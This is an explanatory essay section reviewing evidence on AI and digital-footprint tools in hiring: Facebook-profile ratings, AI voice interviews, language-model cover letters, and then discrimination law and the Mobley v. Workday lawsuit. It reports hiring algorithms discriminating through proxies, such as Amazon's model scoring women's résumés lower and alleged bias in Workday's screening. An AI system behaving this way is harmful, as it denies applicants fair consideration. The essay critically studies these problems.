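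Horn, Kaminsky and Behrend rejected the article's subtitle, "Shiny New Objects or a Brave New World?", as a false dichotomy. They saw recorded interviews and games as natural developments of older methods, and wanted researchers to study the features that differ. For example, Horn and Behrend had found that video interviews were more mentally demanding for candidates who could see themselves on the screen. Findings like this remain useful when the software changes, whereas a comparison between one product and one traditional interview has to be repeated for each new product.

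*In Defense of Practical Theory* (Adler and Boyce, 2016) argues against prediction without understanding. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues had demanded theory in one place and welcomed raw trial and error in another, and Adler and Boyce wanted them to firmly choose theory. They pointed out that psychologists had already tried trial and error, which they called dustbowl empiricism. For decades, researchers correlated hundreds of personality scales with job performance and found so little consistency that many gave up on personality. Clear patterns emerged only in 1991, when Barrick and Mount sorted the results by the Big Five personality traits.

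Adler and Boyce conceded that a learning algorithm might be quicker than a person to detect that a signal had stopped working. But the algorithm's owner still could not anticipate the failure or explain it. An employer also could not tell a rejected candidate, or a judge, why liking the *Godfather* films should count toward a job. An employee whom an algorithm rates as lacking leadership potential also doesn't learn what to improve.

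These are good reasons to want an explanation, but they don't show that theory predicts better. Sackett and colleagues' figures for biographical data suggest that it predicts worse. When developers score each answer by how well it predicted performance in the past, the average validity is 0.38. When they score answers by what ought to matter in theory, it is 0.22. But Adler and Boyce recall that biographical items used to gain and lose validity across time and populations for no known reason. A scoring key built without theory may therefore predict well where it was developed, provided someone keeps checking that it still does.

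### Recruiters reading Facebook profiles

In *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues tested whether recruiters' ratings of Facebook profiles predict job performance, which studies that only infer traits cannot show. They saved the profiles of 416 students who were looking for work or about to start a job. Eighty-six recruiters, who saw only the profiles, rated the students' suitability and ten qualities such as intelligence and work ethic. About a year later, the researchers contacted the students again and then obtained performance ratings from the supervisors of 142 of them.

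The recruiters' suitability ratings had a correlation of −0.07 with overall performance, and their average ratings of the ten qualities had a correlation of −0.12. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. After correction for error in the supervisors' ratings, the plausible range for the suitability correlation was −0.25 to 0.09. The study is therefore strong evidence against a correlation of 0.2, though it can't rule out the 0.08 in the opening example. The students' self-reported college admission test scores and their confidence in their own abilities did predict their performance, so it was not simply unpredictable.

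The researchers also tested whether the Facebook ratings improved on predictions from conventional measures. Admission scores, personality questionnaires and other conventional measures together correlated with overall performance at R = 0.44. Adding the Facebook ratings raised this to 0.47, which was not a significant gain. The increase came mostly from a negative weight on the ten qualities, so the formula would have lowered students' predicted performance when recruiters rated them highly on those qualities.

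One explanation is that recruiters didn't agree on what they saw. When a second recruiter rated 90 of the profiles, the reliability of the suitability ratings was only 0.23. Lievens and Van Iddekinge (2016), in *Reducing the Noise From Scraping Social Media Content*, another reply to Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues, proposed four conditions for doing better:

1. Link each signal to a quality that the job requires.
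2. Combine many signals rather than relying on one.
3. Standardize how raters or software extract the information.
4. Combine the results by formula, not by impression.

Both men later helped test much of this advice in Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020), *What's on job seekers' social media sites?* One group of recruiters gave 81 of the earlier students a single overall rating. Another group took 20 minutes of training, spent 15 minutes on each profile and rated five defined qualities, using examples of behavior that merited low, middling and high scores. Two recruiters rated each student, and the researchers averaged their scores. The simple ratings correlated 0.07 with how well the students did their assigned tasks, and the structured ratings −0.06. The structured ratings also correlated −0.22 with willingness to help beyond the job's requirements. Structure therefore did not improve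 prediction in this sample, but the sample was small and came from the earlier study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

Both studies tested human readers, whereas Chamorro-Premuzic's claim is about algorithms. An algorithm might well do better than the recruiters. Their ratings of conscientiousness correlated only 0.08 with the students' own answers, compared with about 0.3 for the model trained on likes. Zhang and colleagues suggested studying machine scoring in future research. But they also thought Facebook pages might contain little that is relevant to many jobs, which would limit algorithms as well as recruiters.

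### Interviews conducted by AI

The largest recent experiment tested a different claim by Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues, that technology can make interviews cheaper, more standardized and more valid. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI voice agent, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and a standardized test before deciding whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to the AI or to a human.

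Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also gave increases of 18 percent in job starts and 17 percent in people still employed after 30 days. These percentages refer to all applicants, so the share of new employees who stayed a month hardly changed. The firm hired more people from the same pool, and Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of those it hired.

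They attribute the result to consistency. The AI's interviews were more structured and less variable than those of many different recruiters, but the AI still responded to what each applicant said. This fits the work of Sackett and colleagues, who rank structured interviews highly. The result is good evidence that a machine can collect useful information about applicants for a routine job, but it doesn't show that the machine can judge them, or that voices or digital footprints predict performance.

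In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing incremental validity. They advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and an automated résumé score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed this interview, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it. The standard error of the difference was 8.5 percentage points, so the true benefit could be from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

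They also analyzed 4,372 earlier candidates. For junior jobs, a model using conventional information had a 62 percent chance of ranking a candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. With the AI report, the chance was 79 percent. For other jobs, it rose from 78 to 86 percent. Part of the improvement came from checking résumés. In a second experiment, about 21 percent of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of.

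The study by Aka and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that a new tool adds something to an old one, but the old one is a résumé, which is easy to improve on. The outcome was also another interview, and people who did well in the first may simply be good at interviews. The researchers had no data on job performance, and two of them worked for micro1, which makes the AI interviewer.

Interviews also take applicants' time. About three-quarters of those invited did not complete the 30-to-40-minute interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes another field experiment, which tested recorded interviews scored by AI. Aka and colleagues report that requiring these interviews cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53 percent, and that the best-qualified were especially likely to leave. An employer can therefore end up with a worse hire even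 if the tool ranks the remaining candidates accurately.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues warned that talent signals can change over time, and they considered the analysis of people's writing a promising way to infer talent. Applicants can now use language models to write, which tests both points. A letter written for a particular job used to take effort and skill, so employers could learn something about the writer from it.

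In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for individual projects. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job posting. Employers paid a premium for tailored applications before language models became common, but the premium then disappeared. Galdin said in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers had relied on such clues because they receive around 60 applications within minutes on the site.

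Tailoring became a weaker signal as it became more common, as happened with curly fries. Employers stopped paying extra for it, but that didn't give them a new way to tell candidates apart.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to a cover-letter tool on the same site raised applicants' chances of hearing back, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved letters without bringing more interview invitations, and that recruiters who learned that applicants were using the models placed more value on good letters written by people. Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that generative AI can also make differences in skill easier to see, if skilled people get more out of it.

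The same problem can affect any tool that infers personality from text. If an applicant has a language model write or polish the text, the software is partly scoring the language model's writing. Live interviews and supervised work samples are harder to delegate, which gives employers another reason to prefer them.

### Human and machine judgment

In his 2024 interview with The Week, Chamorro-Premuzic said that a human expert aided by AI makes the best hiring decisions. How well the evidence supports this depends on what the expert and the AI each do.

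The experiments on AI interviews support some use of machines to collect information. Lievens and Van Iddekinge cite a 2013 meta-analysis in which formulas outperformed human judgment at combining information in hiring and college admissions. A formula weighs the same facts the same way for every candidate, which people tend not to do, so letting an expert adjust the result can make it worse. Aka and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and others in which managers who overrode a job test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

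Chamorro-Premuzic recognized this danger in his 2017 article. He wrote that most interviewers can't ignore their intuition, and compared them to people who keep their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. His later formula works only if the expert can set intuition aside or has information the machine lacks.

The recent experiments don't settle whether a human improves an AI's hiring judgment, because people made the decisions in all of them. Aka and colleagues compared recruiters who had an AI report with recruiters who didn't, which tested whether AI improves human judgment. To test what the human adds, an employer would have to let the software choose some hires alone and compare their later performance with that of hires an expert had approved.

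A call center that hires thousands of people can make that comparison. It is much harder for a company choosing a chief executive, because most scoring algorithms need to learn from many earlier cases. Chamorro-Premuzic's argument for the human expert is strongest for this kind of hire, although the expert also has few earlier cases to learn from.

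## Privacy, consent and discrimination

Employers might be wrong to use a digital tool even if it predicted job performance well. In 2016, Chamorro-Premuzic and three other psychologists thought that employers could now learn more about candidates "than they probably should." They warned that the new tools are extremely likely to identify a person's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation along with any talent. They also warned that people may consent to the use of their data without understanding what that involves, or may not know that anyone is using it. Finally, they argued that even a fundamentally sound tool deserves extra scrutiny if it contributes to adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for a legally protected group.

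### What else a footprint reveals

There was already strong evidence for the first concern. In their 2013 study of Facebook likes, Kosinski and colleagues also predicted attributes unrelated to work. Given one Black and one white American at random, their model correctly identified which was which 95 percent of the time. The figure was 93 percent for a man and a woman, and 88 percent for a gay and a straight man. The model predicted personality much less accurately. Even for openness, the trait it predicted best, it would rank two random people correctly only about 64 percent of the time.

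Users could hardly have guessed what their likes revealed. Fewer than 5 percent of those the researchers classed as gay had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on likes with no obvious connection to sexual orientation.

Photos and voices raise the same problem. In *Ethics of AI-Enabled Recruiting and Selection*, a review of 51 works, Hunkenschroer and Luetge (2022) note that software can predict sexual orientation, race, age and physical attractiveness from images and recordings. For this they cite, among other works, *The Legal and Ethical Implications of Using AI in Hiring*, which Chamorro-Premuzic wrote with Ben Dattner, Richard Buchband and Lucinda Schettler for Harvard Business Review in 2019. The following account of that article is based on their review, not on the article itself.

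Hunkenschroer and Luetge class the article among those that warn about AI hiring, because it raises many unanswered questions about accuracy, privacy, ethics and the law. They cite it for doubts about mining social media, since people post for other purposes and may not have agreed to the analysis. They also cite it on whether employers should reject people for their tone of voice, which is largely physical and hard to change. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues described voice profiling in 2016 without raising that objection. The article also mentions that AI could benefit millions of applicants by giving them feedback on their strengths and what to improve.

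### Why deleting an attribute is not enough

According to Hunkenschroer and Luetge, Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar argued in another 2019 article that AI can reduce human bias because developers can teach it to ignore personal attributes and consider only skills and behavior. This is hard because other data can serve as a proxy for an attribute the employer has not asked about. A zip code, for example, can stand in for race.

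Suppose a firm once had 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The groups were equally capable, but managers hired 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. A developer trains a model on these decisions after deleting the column that records each person's group. The data still include where people live, and 80 percent of group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20 percent of group B.

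The managers therefore hired 46 percent of northerners (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30) and 34 percent of southerners. The model learns to score northerners higher, although living in the north has nothing to do with ability. If the firm uses it to select 500 of 1,000 similar applicants, it selects all the northerners, who include 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The model thus selects people from group B at 0.25 times the rate for group A, compared with 0.6 times when the managers did the hiring.

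Deleting the column did help a little, since a model given that column would have chosen only group A. The developer could delete the address as well, but a school, a first language or a taste in music might then serve as a proxy instead. When a model uses thousands of likes, nobody can check every possible proxy by eye. A better remedy is to train the model on how well people worked instead of on whom managers hired, though managers' performance ratings can be biased too.

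Hunkenschroer and Luetge describe an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on data about its top performers, most of whom were men. The algorithm gave women's résumés lower scores, and Amazon abandoned it in 2018. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that human recruiters were not neutral either, as their ratings of Facebook profiles favored women and white applicants.

An employer has to compare selection rates by group to find this kind of bias, which requires the attribute that the developer deleted. Such data may become scarcer in the United States. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted 2–1 in 2026 for a proposal to end the workforce demographic reports that employers file. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the vote did not itself abolish the reports. Commissioner Kotagal argued that employers would still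 need demographic data to analyze adverse impact and validate their tests.

### When a difference becomes adverse impact

The usual American test for adverse impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths guideline, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's selection rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

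Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 30/50 = 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.8. The tool would have had to select 40 women to reach it. If it had selected 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

Adverse impact is not automatically illegal. The Supreme Court first recognized liability for it in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often, and neither was significantly related to success in the job. A claim now has three steps:

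1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the adverse impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact.

At the second step, weak evidence of validity becomes a legal problem. A publisher of established tests can cite decades of studies, while a vendor that scores Facebook likes has little evidence that likes predict performance. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues therefore saw adverse impact as a reason to demand more research on new tools, especially those that scrape public records.

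The third step could favor the new tools. Intelligence tests have tended to exclude disadvantaged groups, so employers who want a diverse workforce have often given them less weight, with some loss of accuracy. Hunkenschroer and Luetge report that Chamorro-Premuzic and other colleagues argued in 2019 that AI could avoid this trade-off by optimizing its scoring for both accuracy and fairness. If a digital tool predicted performance as well as an intelligence test and had less adverse impact, an applicant could point to it as the better alternative. Nobody has yet shown that digital footprints predict performance that well.

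### The federal retreat in 2026

The Trump administration wants to greatly reduce the employer's burden. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to adverse impact cases, which lawyers usually call "disparate impact" cases. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion to help carry out that order.

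The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.) On its reading of the law, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job would create liability.

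The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam and the city had to choose between risking adverse impact claims and discarding the results. The city discarded them, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office also objects to the burden of proving validity, counting 34 essential documentation requirements for a study of whether a test predicts performance and 25 for a study of construct validity.

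Under the opinion, aptitude tests are presumptively job-related, and the same reasoning would probably protect a personality questionnaire. A model that rewards applicants for liking curly fries is a harder case. Its vendor could argue that the signal is helpful because it improves prediction, but a rejected applicant could call it arbitrary.

According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. It also does not address age discrimination. The 1978 Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared, but the law firm Ogletree reported that the EEOC planned to rescind their interpretive parts, with a final decision projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By contrast, 14 state attorneys general declared in September that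 liability for adverse impact remains valid under both state and federal law, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring concerns Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's tools and got none, with some rejections coming within hours.

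Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have served as a proxy for his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools evaluate qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

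A gap in a work history could also act as a proxy, revealing an illness that the applicant never mentioned. HR Dive reports that Judge Rita Lin allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin had dismissed the claim earlier, but the plaintiff strengthened it by linking her rejections to screening based on medical leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery.

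Lin rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed claims of adverse impact. On June 22, 2026, she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged Workday designs and operates its tools in California. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a July ruling in which the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal over the federal age claims. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of applicants, and the court has scheduled a hearing on the request for March 9, 2027.

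None of these rulings establishes that the tools discriminate. To prove adverse impact, the plaintiffs need selection rates for comparable people in different groups. Citing a Workday witness, they say employers received more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone with 100 applications would expect seven or eight offers, but people who apply for 100 jobs are often those whom employers keep rejecting, whatever the reason.

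### Whether applicants can refuse

Some employers would answer the privacy concern by asking for permission. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 70 percent of respondents agreed that employers have the right to check their social networking profiles when evaluating them, but they also cite research in which candidates found such checks unfair. Accepting that a recruiter may read a profile is different from accepting that software may infer sexual orientation from it, because people know roughly what a recruiter will see but cannot know what a model will infer.

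Suppose an employer explained all of this and made sharing optional. Hunkenschroer and Luetge point out that applicants usually have less power than employers, so even a well-informed applicant may be unable to refuse without ending up at a disadvantage. This can happen even if the employer never penalizes anyone for refusing. Suppose footprint scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the employer assumes that people who refuse would score 50. Everyone who expects to score more than 50 then has a reason to share. If they all do, the remaining applicants average 25, and once the employer realizes this, everyone who expects to score more than 25 has a reason to share too. This continues until the employer takes a refusal as a sign of a very low score.

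Real applicants can't predict their scores so precisely, but they face this pressure whenever an employer treats refusal as a bad sign. An employer could reduce it by offering another test that counts equally and not telling the decision-makers which test each applicant took. In Europe, employers may not need consent at all. Hunkenschroer and Luetge describe the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring informed consent for any use of personal data, but consent is only one of several legal grounds under the regulation.

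Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz (2022) argue in *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?* that applicants have a right to withhold information about matters such as marriage, pregnancy and religion. Inference also weakens this older protection, since withholding information does little for applicants if software can estimate it. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz recognize that employers have a legitimate interest in learning whether applicants are qualified, and they conclude that AI hiring does not inherently violate human rights. In their view, much depends on what data an employer uses and how it got them.

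In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that the hiring software company uses social media profiles to score how likely applicants are to succeed, without giving them a choice. According to Mills, they argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, and that applicants have a legal right to know about them and challenge them. Eightfold disputes the claims. If the plaintiffs win, vendors could owe applicants notice and a chance to correct errors even where a tool has no adverse impact. The case is closer than Mobley's to Chamorro-Premuzic's concern about people who don't know that anyone is using their data.

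### The comparison with advertising

Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues partly played down the privacy problem by comparing hiring with targeted advertising. They said that advertisers also predict behavior from personal data, apparently without many ethical concerns, and that people gain less from a relevant ad than from a relevant job.

The comparison with advertising works best for people who aren't looking for a job. The company Entelo claimed it could search 200 million profiles from 50 online sources and identify people likely to change jobs within three months. Someone who gets an unexpected offer this way can ignore it, as they would an ad. But the prediction could harm them if their current employer saw it.

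The comparison leaves out rejected applicants. An irrelevant ad does almost no harm, whereas a mistaken rejection can deprive someone of a job. If 100 people apply for one position, all 100 give up some privacy and one gets the job. The benefit to that person may be large, but it can't justify the process to the other 99 unless the tool also treats them fairly.

Advertising also raises ethical problems, particularly when the ads are for jobs. Hunkenschroer and Luetge cite a study in which Facebook showed ads for supermarket cashier positions to an audience that was 85 percent women. People who don't see an ad may not know about the job, and they receive no rejection that they could challenge.

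### Safeguards

Chamorro-Premuzic later addressed these problems more directly in *Will your social media profile replace your CV?*, an undated AMBA & BGA article based on *The Future of Recruitment*, his 2022 book with Franziska Leutner and Reece Akhtar. The three authors favor using digital footprints in hiring, and two of them have a commercial interest in the subject, because Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar founded the assessment company Deeper Signals, which Akhtar runs. Even so, they hope readers hear "alarm bells," and they propose several safeguards.

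- *Relevance.* Employers should request only records that are relevant.
- *Disclosure.* Applicants should know which records the employer wants and how the algorithm processes and weighs them.
- *Protection of the data.* Employers and developers should safeguard applicants' privacy.
- *Human decision.* Algorithms should inform people's decisions, not replace them.

They also ask whether developers can show that their tools have no adverse impact, and what anyone can do about the imbalance of power between applicants and employers. They leave the second question open.

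Requesting records is better than scraping them, because the applicant at least knows that the employer has them. But relevance is a hard standard to apply when a model selects the signals. Before Kosinski and colleagues analyzed their data, nobody would have called liking curly fries relevant to intelligence. An employer could insist on a plausible link to the job, as Lievens and Van Iddekinge advised, but it would then have to discard some signals that predict well.

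Full disclosure is difficult for a similar reason. In a simple model, a developer can list how much each like adds to a score, but an applicant would learn little from thousands of such weights. Leutner, Akhtar and Chamorro-Premuzic nevertheless expect algorithms to make hiring decisions easy to explain. They also praise "one click" applications that take seconds to analyze, which leave applicants little time to understand what the click reveals.

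Human review helps only if the reviewer can spot the problem. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 can't tell whether a proxy for race lowered it. Selection rates by group would show whether something was wrong, but vendors may keep them private. In May 2026, a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs in the Workday case access to the company's bias-testing data. The court held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had curated them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

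New York City already requires employers to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using an AI hiring tool. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement was ineffective, and Mills reports that the city has since issued its first real fines.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, including systems that target job ads, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act's duties for high-risk systems include checking training data for bias, telling candidates about the system and arranging human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

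Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as covering job candidates, so it would rule out the software for reading emotions in candidates' voices that Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues described in 2016. But the ban would not stop an employer from estimating an applicant's neuroticism from Facebook posts, because the Commission applies it only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices.
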